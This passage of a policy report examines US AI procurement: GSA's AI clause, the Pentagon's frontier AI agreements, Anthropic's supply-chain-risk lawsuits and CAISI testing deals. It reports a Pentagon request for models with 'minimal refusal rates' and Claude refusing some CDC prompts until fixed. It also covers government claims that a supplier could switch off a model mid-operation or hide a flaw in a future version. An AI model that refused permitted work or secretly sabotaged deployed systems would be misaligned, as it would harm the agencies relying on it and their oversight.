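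The directive also affected agencies that had no part in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Washington Technology's *Agencies begin to shed Anthropic contracts following Trump’s directive* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pledged to remove Anthropic's products from his department. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) lists other users, including the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, where nearly 10,000 people work, and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which had used Claude to help plan a drive on Mars. Some of these users may have bought Claude outside OneGov.

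GSA has not publicly identified the contract power it used. In its statement, it cited the president's directive and its responsibilities under his AI Action Plan, but no clause, breach or notice period. GSA probably had the power to end the deal, because federal contracts for commercial products ordinarily let the government terminate for its own convenience, without alleging fault by the supplier. Taking a product off the schedule prevents new purchases, but an agency with an existing order would normally have to end that order separately.

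On March 26 a federal court in California issued a preliminary injunction that paused the directive. In response, on April 3, 35 days after the removal, GSA (2026) withdrew its February announcement and restored Anthropic to its previous status on the schedule and in GSA's chat tool. The April statement does not mention the OneGov deal by name, but the deal must have resumed, since Anthropic extended it in September.

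The civilian agencies' access depended on a dispute between Anthropic and another part of the US government, even though the agencies had not complained about the service and Anthropic had not withdrawn it. No term in the guides addresses this situation.

### The GSA's AI clause

A week after the removal, GSA published a draft of standard terms for AI purchases. Unlike anything else in OneGov, the public can read this document in full. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have overridden any conflicting terms of the supplier, including its commercial licence. The rules on data were strict:

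- The government would own everything officials entered and everything the model produced.
- Companies could not use this data to train or improve their models.
- Company staff could read it only when strictly necessary, and the government would be able to see a log of each access.
- The data had to stay in agreed locations, apart from other customers' data.
- When the contract ended, the company had to delete the data and certify in writing that it had done so.

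The draft also gave the government an irrevocable licence to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose" for the duration of the contract. The model could not refuse a request because of the company's discretionary policies, though the company would not have to retrain it. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about this kind of company restriction, which the draft would have ruled out for civilian buyers too. Suppliers could use only American AI systems. They also had to make commercial efforts to follow "unbiased AI principles", which required a model to be truthful and not to favour "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion".

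Under the draft clause, the government could suspend use until the company fixed performance problems. If an agency ended the contract because the company had broken the unbiased-AI principles, the company had to pay the reasonable costs of removing the system. A company replacing a model had to make a reasonable effort to let the government test a major successor alongside the old one for 30 days. The draft did not cover price. It also let the parties to an individual order revise the paragraphs on data, licensing and model changes, so even a published clause would not have reliably shown what a particular agency had agreed to.

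Suppliers objected to how GSA released the draft clause as well as to its substance. GSA used a routine schedule update instead of ordinary rulemaking, which left little time for comments, according to Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026). GSA extended the comment deadline to April 3 and dropped the clause from that update.

GSA issued a revised draft on June 17. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes considerable concessions to industry. The clause would now apply only where a language model processed government data. GSA replaced the "any lawful" licence with one limited to the work in the contract. It also replaced the ban on foreign AI with a duty to maximize the use of American models. An agency would have to give written notice and a chance to fix the problem before it could terminate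 for cause and charge removal costs. The draft kept the ban on training with government data.

The Professional Services Council, a trade association for government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence but still wanted more time to comply and changes to the data ownership provisions (PSC, 2026). *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) describes the main complaints in the more than 75 comments submitted by the August deadline. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule, arguing that GSA had no authority to impose it across the government and that a platform provider can't be responsible for models it does not control. Nvidia objected that the clause put duties on publishers of open models, who may never see government data and so could not comply.

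The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, whose members sell to the government through GSA contracts, argued that contractors cannot stop commercial AI providers from having people review content. If that is right, a reseller could sign the clause and still be unable to meet its privacy terms, so the promise would have to come from the company that runs the model.

GSA issued the final clause at the end of September as a "class deviation", a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause became mandatory for new contracts on October 19 and that contracting officers may add it to existing ones. The final clause drops most of the "unbiased AI principles" and instead requires suppliers to use "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate and objective.

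The final clause, however, lets the government suspend use "at any time", whereas the June draft allowed suspension until the company had dealt with performance issues. GSA also capped what a supplier can owe for removing a system after a termination for cause at 25% of the affected order. The cap would be 25 cents on a $1 order, though orders under the new usage-based deals should be larger.

Most of those who reacted were relieved. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, said "Hallelujah" about the removal of the bias language (quoted in Will 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, still objected to the government's right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". She thought officials could use that phrase to reject companies whose output they disliked.

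It is harder to establish which of these terms apply to the OneGov deals. GSA announced on September 10 that OpenAI's new agreement incorporates its "AI terms and conditions", but by then GSA had published only drafts. The agreement was due to take effect on October 1, before the final clause became mandatory. Wiley's second alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), adds that GSA planned to put the clause into schedule contracts through an update on November 6. OpenAI may have accepted the June draft, the final text or a version negotiated for this deal, and the executed agreement would show which.

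## The Pentagon's contracts with four AI companies

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which took Claude off GSA's schedule for five weeks, arose from negotiations over a military contract that the public had never seen. In September 2026, a lawsuit made parts of that contract public, along with parts of the matching agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI. The released pages contain a good deal about what the US military was buying, but much less about price, data handling, exclusivity and termination.

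### The 2025 awards

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced the four awards on July 14, 2025, although OpenAI's agreement had started on June 16. The announcement, CDAO (2025), discloses almost no terms apart from the $200 million ceiling on each award. It describes the work as "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a chain of steps with little supervision, and does not mention data handling, exclusivity or termination.

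The Pentagon's short award notices also state how much money was obligated, meaning legally committed. Google's notice, which EnvZone's *Google Public Sector Lands $200M DOD Contract to Develop Frontier AI* (2025) reproduces, lists $1,999,998 obligated on an agreement valued at $200 million. The notices for OpenAI and Anthropic give the same two figures, as does a notice for a San Francisco company called AIQ Phase LLC, in EnvZone's *AIQ Phase Secures $200M Defense Agreement to Build Next-Gen AI Capabilities* (2025). The AIQ Phase notice is presumably for xAI's award, because it has the same date as Google's and the next agreement number after Anthropic's, but anyone searching the notices for "xAI" could easily miss it.

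At signing, the Pentagon had committed about $8 million of an advertised $800 million. *HQ08832590012*, the entry for OpenAI's agreement in the commercial federal contracts database HigherGov, shows that the commitment to OpenAI had grown by only $1 by the end of March 2026. The entry lists $1,999,999 as the most the agreement could pay, but also includes the Pentagon's own figure of $200 million. Perhaps the lower figure covers only the work ordered so far. But by then the Pentagon had extended the agreement by a year and expanded it to classified networks, so either it funded the expansion through another contract or the database was out of date.

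None of these figures is a unit price. The notices call the awards "fixed amount" agreements, which normally pay set sums for set pieces of work, so the closest equivalent to a unit price would be the payment for each deliverable. The government blacked out the descriptions of the deliverables that the Pentagon added in later versions of the agreements. Another government could learn very little from a payment without knowing what it was for. The ceiling and the obligated sum are therefore graded "official summary", and the unit price is graded "not public".

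### Other transaction agreements

All four awards are other transaction agreements. Calibre Defence's *Anthropic awarded DoD agreement for frontier AI* describes these as flexible but legally binding, and says the Pentagon uses them to fund research and prototypes without following all the regulations for traditional contracts. Congress wanted the military to be able to work with companies that find those regulations too burdensome, and AI companies are one example.

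The ordinary regulations also help outsiders, though. A typical federal contract incorporates dozens of standard clauses by number, and the government publishes the text of every one. If an agency blacks out the termination section, a reader can still make a decent guess at what it says. But the parties to an other transaction agreement negotiate most of the terms themselves, so there may be no standard text to look up. The database fields also suit these agreements poorly. HigherGov's entry for OpenAI's agreement lists the pricing type as "Other" and the number of bidders as "Not Applicable", although it also describes the award as competed.

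Federal law also exempts proposals, business plans and technical information from FOIA for five years if a company submitted them to the Pentagon in confidence to win an agreement of this kind. The exemption does not cover the signed agreement itself.

Ordinary military contracts can also be hidden from the public. The journalist Jack Poulson found that the Pentagon had deleted the public records of roughly $200 million in AI surveillance contracts, including a $142 million contract for Project Maven, which applies AI to drone and satellite surveillance. Poulson reports in *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records* that a defence official justified the deletion by citing national security exceptions in the ordinary procurement rules. So the Pentagon might have disclosed little about the four AI agreements even under standard contracts.

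### The lawsuit and the released pages

The Intercept asked the Pentagon for the contracts and then sued. FOIA lets a requester sue without first filing an internal appeal once an agency misses its legal deadline. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit that uses lawsuits to press for safer AI, worked on the case. The Berkman Klein Center's *Impact Litigation for Safe AI* calls LASST the first group of its kind.

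The Intercept published its findings on September 8, 2026, nearly 14 months after the Pentagon announced the awards. The roughly 400 pages, which LASST has posted online, cover the four original agreements and some later amendments. Only one document, OpenAI's, concerns a deployment on classified networks.

All four agreements contain an "information sharing" provision, which is their most informative passage on data. The Pentagon can give the companies benchmark datasets (test problems for measuring a model), briefings on military missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies comment on its AI strategy and brief it on how their models perform and where the technology is heading. Google also agreed to report on how adversaries use AI. Some of these exchanges take place in classified settings.

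The provision gives the Pentagon early warning of what the next models will be able to do, which ordinary customers rarely get. The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of those models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told The Intercept that this creates a conflict of interest because the companies are assessing their own products.

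But the provision is about what the two sides tell each other, and a full data-handling clause would cover much more. The Intercept's account does not describe any limits on how long a company may keep military prompts or on who may read them. The contract language it quotes makes the training question more pressing. The Pentagon may share information "to inform development / release of technologies", and all four contracts refer to future "iterative refinement of frontier AI models". A company could presumably use what it learns from the military to improve its models, and a careful clause would specify whether those improvements may go into the commercial version. Data handling gets the grade "released with redactions", but the important parts are still missing.

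The Pentagon did not commit itself to a single supplier, since it signed four near-identical agreements within a month. Even without an exclusivity clause, one company could still become the only supplier. The federal statute on prototype agreements allows the Pentagon to give the maker of a successful prototype a follow-on production contract without another competition, if it originally chose the company through competitive procedures. HigherGov records OpenAI's award as competed, and HigherGov's *HQ08832590014* does the same for Anthropic's, so both appear to meet that condition. A company's advantage would then come from the size and length of the follow-on contract. That advantage is weaker than usual here because three rivals hold agreements of the same kind.

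Less is publicly known about termination than about the other three terms. The Intercept's articles on the documents do not describe a termination clause, and even the ordinary end dates are unclear. Anthropic announced a two-year agreement, but the Pentagon's notice gave one year as the expected duration of the work. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and then cancelled its contracts with the company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. For a company in that position, any negotiated notice period might matter less than the government's powers outside the contract.

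### "Minimal refusal rates"

The disputed phrase "minimal refusal rates" comes from modification P00003 to OpenAI's agreement, which lists testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models" among OpenAI's deliverables. The modification defines these as models designed for national security that seldom decline a request. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes how explanations of the document changed.

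| When | Who | Position on the released text |
|---|---|---|
| February 6, 2026 | OpenAI and the government | Both signed a separate document that indicates agreement to an expanded P00003 |
| After the release | Justice Department lawyer for the Pentagon | It is the signed and executed version |
| Hours later | The same lawyer | Disregard that; the Pentagon needs time to investigate |
| After the withdrawal | Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official | It may be a draft, but he is unsure what it is |
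| Days later | The same lawyer | It is not the final version, and the correct one will follow at some point |
| Later still | Jacob Bliss, a Pentagon spokesperson | The phrase is not in any "active" contract with OpenAI |

OpenAI itself says the Pentagon proposed the wording, so the military did ask for a model that would rarely refuse. It is unclear whether OpenAI ever agreed to supply one.

The signed document from February 6 is weaker evidence that it did than it looks, because a signature only proves agreement to whatever text it was attached to. If the Pentagon kept the signature form and the contract text as separate files, an official could have matched the right form with the wrong draft. The lawyer's first confirmation also adds less than it seems to, because a government lawyer would usually rely on what Pentagon officials had passed along. The withdrawal has the same weakness.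 It came after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, and the lawyer produced no other document to support it.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the company had never agreed to contract language requiring minimal refusal rates, while Bliss said only that the phrase does not appear in any active contract. Bliss's statement would be true even if OpenAI had accepted the phrase on February 6 and the parties had removed it when they signed the next version three weeks later. He may not have chosen the word "active" with that in mind, but his statement doesn't independently support OpenAI's broader denial.

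OpenAI's explanation, that the document was an early draft, is still plausible. Contract negotiations produce many near-identical files, and the lawyer made the later correction during a lawsuit, where a false statement could have professional consequences. But for the explanation to be true, the Pentagon would have had to make the same mistake more than once, since The Intercept reports that two released documents show the request. Officials would also have had to clear the drafts for release despite a records request that excluded drafts, and then confirm one of them as final.

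The next version of the contract, dated February 27, has the same heading about Mission Models, but the government blacked out all the text beneath it. Tiedeman promised The Intercept a full account of the error and then stopped replying. The Pentagon does not appear to have released a corrected P00003 since. It could probably settle the matter by releasing the page of the executed version that contains the definition, along with a signature form that identifies the text by date or page count.

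The phrase itself is less clear than the argument about it suggests. Khlaaf took it to mean little or no safeguards. But the consumer version of ChatGPT declined when The Intercept asked it to prioritize targets for drone strikes, and a military customer might want a model that answers such questions while keeping other limits. The released text does not describe which requests the Pentagon wanted the model to accept. (The Intercept has been suing OpenAI since 2024 over the use of its articles to train ChatGPT, which it discloses in its coverage. The contested document came from the Pentagon.)

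### The clauses OpenAI published

OpenAI voluntarily released some contract wording months before the court case produced anything. The release followed a change in what the Pentagon wanted from its suppliers. *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Lee, Barna et al.) describes a January 2026 strategy to put an "any lawful use" clause in AI contracts. The next month, OpenAI agreed to put ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, the military's platform for general AI tools. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the Pentagon asked for "all lawful uses" there too, and that OpenAI spent months considering whether its staff would accept the deployment.

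OpenAI's classified-network deal followed on February 27. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which the company posted the next day, includes two paragraphs of contract language. The contract language allows the Pentagon to use the system for "all lawful purposes". The system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, or be used for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as consistent with a list of existing laws and orders.

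These limits mostly restate what the law already requires. If department policy stopped requiring human control over some weapon, the published sentence would no longer rule out that use. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* similarly argues that the government regards some domestic mass surveillance as legal, so a promise to obey the law would not prevent it.

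OpenAI says the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so that later changes would not loosen the limits. The published text only partly supports this. It cites the January 25, 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which suggests that the parties meant that version. But the years attached to the surveillance statutes are only the years Congress passed them, and the phrases "applicable law" and "Department policy" have no date. A sentence elsewhere in the contract might exclude later changes to all of them, but OpenAI has not published one.

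After heavy criticism, OpenAI added two more clauses on March 2. The first bars intentional use of the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". The second extends this to deliberate tracking with personal data bought from commercial sources. This closes a well-known gap, since American agencies can often buy data that they would need a warrant to demand. The new wording is tighter, but it still covers only intentional or deliberate surveillance, so a dispute could depend on whether the military set out to monitor Americans or picked up their data while looking for something else.

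OpenAI also said that military intelligence agencies such as the NSA would not use its services, but it quoted no clause containing this promise. Its post says serving those agencies would take "a new agreement". Sam Altman, its chief executive, said it would take a "follow-on modification", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026). The difference matters because a modification can be a short amendment to an existing deal, like P00003, which became public only through a lawsuit.

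Sources told Axios that the parties had not formally signed the March wording when OpenAI posted it (*OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal*, 2026). OpenAI's spokesperson said in September that the signed agreement reflects the company's limits. The classified-network document released to The Intercept can't confirm this because it is dated February 27, before the March changes. OpenAI did not respond when The Intercept (2026) asked it for specific contract language in March. The posted wording is closer to an official summary than to a published contract, because OpenAI selected it and outsiders can't compare it with the original.

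The parts of the released document that can be compared with OpenAI's post are consistent with it but differ in emphasis. OpenAI presents its security-cleared engineers as a safeguard that keeps company staff "in the loop". In the clause that The Intercept describes, the engineers help government staff set up and use the system, and can work in "warfighting support settings" such as combatant commands. Engineers there might well notice misuse, but The Intercept does not describe any power for them to stop it.

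OpenAI's main safeguard is technical. The company says it provides the models only through the cloud and keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the filters and other controls that run around a model. If OpenAI can update the filters whenever it likes, it can also limit access by blocking a category of requests, without suspending the service or ending the contract. A ministry that relied on such a system would want to know what notice it would get of a block, and who decides when the two sides disagree.

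The blacked-out "System Oversight" section may well cover this. The released documents for Google and xAI have no section of that name, but its absence is little evidence that those companies accepted weaker terms, because the government had not yet produced their classified-network documents when The Intercept published.

OpenAI's post is also the only public statement about termination from a party to the deal. OpenAI wrote that, "as with any contract", it could terminate if the government broke the terms. Ordinary federal contracts give suppliers weaker rights than this implies. Their standard disputes clause requires the contractor to keep working while the two sides resolve a claim, and the government can usually end the contract for its own convenience. An other transaction agreement can depart from both rules, so OpenAI may have negotiated a real right to terminate. The post does not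 give the notice period or say who would decide whether there was a breach.

### The agreements for classified networks

Besides OpenAI's deal for classified systems, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* mentions one for xAI's chatbot Grok. On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, which the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Of the four original suppliers, only Anthropic is missing, since xAI had merged with SpaceX earlier in the year.

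Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) names only seven companies, not including Oracle, so the Pentagon may have added Oracle after the first announcement. The agreements cover two security categories: Impact Level 6, for information classified up to secret, and Impact Level 7, for more sensitive material.

The only thing in the release that resembles a contract term is permission for "lawful operational use". The release gives no price, duration or rules about data. It is also unclear what the Pentagon is getting from each company. SiliconANGLE (2026) points out that Nvidia makes development tools and language models as well as chips, and any of these could be in the deal. An agreement for chips or hosting would need quite different terms from one for access to a model.

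Price, data handling and termination are "not public" for the group as a whole, although OpenAI's post and the February 27 document give a few details of its own deal. On exclusivity, the list of eight companies shows that the Pentagon has not promised all of its classified work to one of them. The list does not show whether each company can serve every kind of mission, or whether any has promised the military priority access to its computing capacity.

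Outside observers have had to rely on the same limited public information. A July letter to the Pentagon about its AI contracts from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) cites the press release for the classified-network agreements. In October, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that the newer deals "appear to" give the Pentagon more control over how it uses the models. The hedge is appropriate because outsiders cannot compare the old clauses with the new ones.

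In George Washington University's *The Pentagon's AI Contracts* (2026), Jessica Tillipman argues that the rules for military AI increasingly come from procurement contracts instead of laws or regulations, which she calls "regulation by contract". If she is right, keeping these contracts secret also keeps some of the rules for military AI from the public. Congress debates laws in public, and agencies usually have to publish their regulations, but the public may have to wait for a lawsuit to see the rules in a contract. In September, The Intercept was still waiting for the classified-network documents from OpenAI's competitors.

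## Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon work

Anthropic's break with the Pentagon led to two lawsuits. The court papers include private emails, internal memos and sworn statements, and they cover matters missing from the released contract pages, such as whether Anthropic could switch Claude off once the military was running it. But they quote very little of the agreements, so most of what the public knows about the terms comes from the two sides' descriptions.

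### How the two sides fell out

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic's usage policy, which lists what customers agree not to do, was less restrictive for Claude Gov users than for commercial customers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the policy allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. It banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

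In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". According to the court, this demand came during talks about GenAI.mil, while The Intercept reports that the break came over a follow-up deal for classified networks. The talks may have covered both. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for what AI can do with huge amounts of information about Americans.

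The Pentagon held that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all of the department's AI contracts include "any lawful use" wording. On February 24 he gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept it. Otherwise, Hegseth would treat Claude as a danger to the military by designating the company a supply-chain risk, or he might treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide it without the restrictions.

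Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. On the morning of March 4, Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei about the latest draft: "I think we are very close here." Hegseth's formal letters reached Anthropic later that day.

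The supply chain risk designation was the first of its kind against an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). Anthropic sued on March 9.

### Two laws and two results

Anthropic had to go to two courts because Hegseth had relied on two statutes, which Congress assigned to different courts for review.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
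|---|---|---|
| Risk covered | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | Sabotage, data extraction or other manipulation of technology that agencies buy |
| Notice to the company | The statute does not require advance notice | Notice and 30 days to respond, with an exception for urgent cases |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
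| Result | Unlawful, August 27, 2026 | Upheld 2–1, September 25, 2026 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She read § 3252 as a law about covert sabotage, but Anthropic had openly refused a contract term. She also found that officials had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for publicly criticizing them, and that they had given it no chance to respond beforehand.

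The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memo by Michael, who wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Pentagon rules assign such risk assessments to the under secretary for intelligence, not to the official negotiating the contract.

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start, refusing in April to pause the § 4713 designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the court weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding that continued use of Claude posed a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority considered it the secretary's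 responsibility to balance the risks of a new technology. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

The difference is partly due to the statutes, since the definition in § 4713 is broader and does not require an adversary. The D.C. Circuit was also reviewing a narrower set of actions. Lin reviewed the president's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic, and the government conceded that the ban had no statutory basis. But the two courts also disagreed about retaliation and notice, even though Anthropic made the same constitutional arguments in both and both considered Michael's memo.

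The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, even though Lin struck down the parallel designation. On October 13 Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November.

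### What the court papers reveal about the terms

The table separates contract wording from each side's account of it.

| Term | Contract wording quoted in the California ruling | Anthropic's account | The government's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | At most the names of the two banned uses, taken from a sworn statement | Two narrow limits that the Pentagon had accepted | An "operational veto" for the company |
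| Notice and wind-down | None | It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier | Up to six months, set by order |
| Changing or switching off a model | None | Impossible once the military has deployed it | At first, possible during an operation; later, a risk in new versions |
| Termination | None | The Pentagon "cancelled" the $200 million agreement | Anthropic's federal contracts had not been terminated yet |

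Accounts differ even on who agreed to the two bans. Anthropic wrote in its complaint, quoted in *Anthropic Sues Over Supply Chain Risk Designation*, that the Pentagon had "previously agreed" to them. Its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with the D.C. Circuit, makes a partly softer claim, that the Pentagon "did not object" when it began using Claude Gov. Lin wrote that the Pentagon's platform partners had agreed to the policy, and Michael's memo mentions Anthropic's terms of service in a contract with "our Prime contractor".

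At least some of the limits therefore seem to have been in an agreement between Anthropic and another company. A records request for the Pentagon's contracts with Anthropic could miss that agreement, and FOIA would not cover it unless an agency had a copy.

The evidence is much better on whether Anthropic could change or disable Claude. Two of its executives gave sworn statements, and the government did not dispute the technical details. Once the military has deployed a Claude model, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see the prompts. To update it, the company has to train a replacement. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test the replacement before the Pentagon approves it. Anthropic therefore could not enforce its usage policy technically or see whether the military was complying, and Lin called the policy "a purely contractual limit".

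Michael warned in a memo on March 2, and again in a sworn statement on March 17, that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. He did not repeat the claim in his next statement, on March 24, and the government's lawyers later argued that the company might hide a flaw in a future version. That risk is harder to rule out, because Anthropic acknowledges that it can influence a model before deployment. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each version and decides when to install it, and that the same worry would apply to many other software suppliers.

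The government also had a more practical complaint. Michael said that at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either ban. Anthropic denies that it ever asked for an approval role in operations. If Michael is right, a commander who needed an exception quickly would have depended on Anthropic to respond in time. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, similarly argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer had filed a brief supporting the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit.

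These technical facts apply only to Claude Gov as the military had installed it. The commercial version has safeguards that can detect what Anthropic considers harmful activity and sometimes intervene while a customer is using it. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the commercial version in 2025, and Claude refused some of its prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A foreign ministry that bought commercial access would be in a position closer to the CDC's than to the Pentagon's.

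The sworn statement that Anthropic cannot see military prompts counts as an "official summary" for data handling, though it describes how the system works and is not a promise about future versions. The termination clause is still "not public".

The government put its whole administrative record on the public court docket, including about 46 pages of emails in which Amodei and Michael argued over the limits and exchanged draft contract language. The drafts show what each side was willing to offer, but the two sides never signed the deal.

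### Contract powers and outside powers

Neither side is known to have ended access by invoking a termination clause. Anthropic refused new terms but did not withdraw Claude, and it repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers. The government acted through a presidential order, an order from Hegseth and the two designations. Lin described these actions as "an exercise of sovereign power, not contractual power", because they went far beyond ending a contract.

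The government had ordinary contracting powers available. Anthropic lists several in its brief, including termination for convenience, termination for breach, stop-work orders and removal of a subcontractor by agreement with the main contractor. These powers come from the standard procurement rules, so they may not all have applied to the $200 million agreement, which was an "other transaction" agreement. They would have been easier to use for Claude access that the Pentagon bought through ordinary contracts with other companies.

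Government lawyers argued that ending the government's own contracts with Anthropic was not enough, because other contractors could still have built Claude into what they sold to the military. The concern is reasonable, since much of the Pentagon's access came through partners. Lin replied that Michael had not raised it in his memo and that existing rules already limit subcontracting with companies the government has suspended or barred.

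Some agencies used contract tools to carry out the president's order. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear arsenal, issued stop-work orders to Anthropic. State Department staff received instructions to cancel everything with the company "ASAP".

The fate of the $200 million agreement is less clear. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit in April that Hegseth had cancelled it, but did not say under which clause. In the California case, the government argued that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet been terminated, and Lin attributed this to her March injunction. The Pentagon may have cancelled the agreement and then reinstated it, or the two sides may have been using "cancelled" and "terminated" differently. A termination notice would help settle the question because it would normally state the authority the Pentagon was using.

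The wind-down period also came from outside the contract. Trump announced a six-month phase-out, Hegseth ordered Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, and the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove the company's products. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help. Anthropic took the six more months of use as proof that there was no emergency. The continued use does weaken the case for denying the company 30 days to respond, but it is not quite proof, because a military can distrust a tool and still need time to replace it.

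A reader who had only the termination clause would therefore have misjudged how access could end. Even if the clause had required 90 days' notice from either side, the president could have ordered agencies to stop using Claude immediately, and the government might have used the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic keep supplying it after the company's own notice had expired. The clause would mainly have helped Anthropic claim compensation. The government's lawyers pointed to a later breach-of-contract claim as one of the company's remedies.

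The two supply-chain statutes control what American agencies and their contractors buy, so they would not directly cut off a foreign government. Export restrictions could, as with the June 2026 directive that affected two Anthropic models. Anyone assessing a foreign government's access would need to read the supplier state's laws alongside the contract and know where the model runs. The Intercept cites a March Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude to help identify targets in Iran, despite Hegseth's ban.

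## US pre-release testing agreements and the withheld review framework

The US government also gets access to frontier models to test them, often before their release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body formerly called the US AI Safety Institute, does this under agreements with five companies. In the summer of 2026 the White House added a framework for reviewing the most capable new models before release. Officials said the framework was finished but would not publish it, and a nonprofit sued for the text.

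### The testing agreements

The institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. It has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The three newer agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, date from May 2026. The main public account of them is *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a press release from NIST, the agency that houses CAISI.

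CAISI can evaluate models before and after release. Companies frequently send it versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can measure the models' underlying capabilities. Staff from other agencies may take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

The press release summarizes the agreements but does not quote them, and it is unclear whether the text of any of the five has become public some other way. Anyone who found a copy of a 2024 agreement would still need to find out what the renegotiation changed.

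The four terms apply differently here because the government is examining the product instead of relying on it. Price probably matters little, and NIST mentions no payment by either side. Data handling mostly concerns the company's secrets, such as the unreleased model and the test results. The agreements support "information-sharing", but NIST does not explain in its release how long CAISI keeps its access or which agencies see the results, nor does it mention termination.

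CAISI's five agreements show that it does not work exclusively with one company. But a company might have promised one government the first chance to test its models. Google DeepMind promised Britain's AI Security Institute "priority technical access", an undefined term, five months before CAISI announced its own agreement with the company. Without the text of the American agreement, outsiders can't tell which institute would get a new model first.

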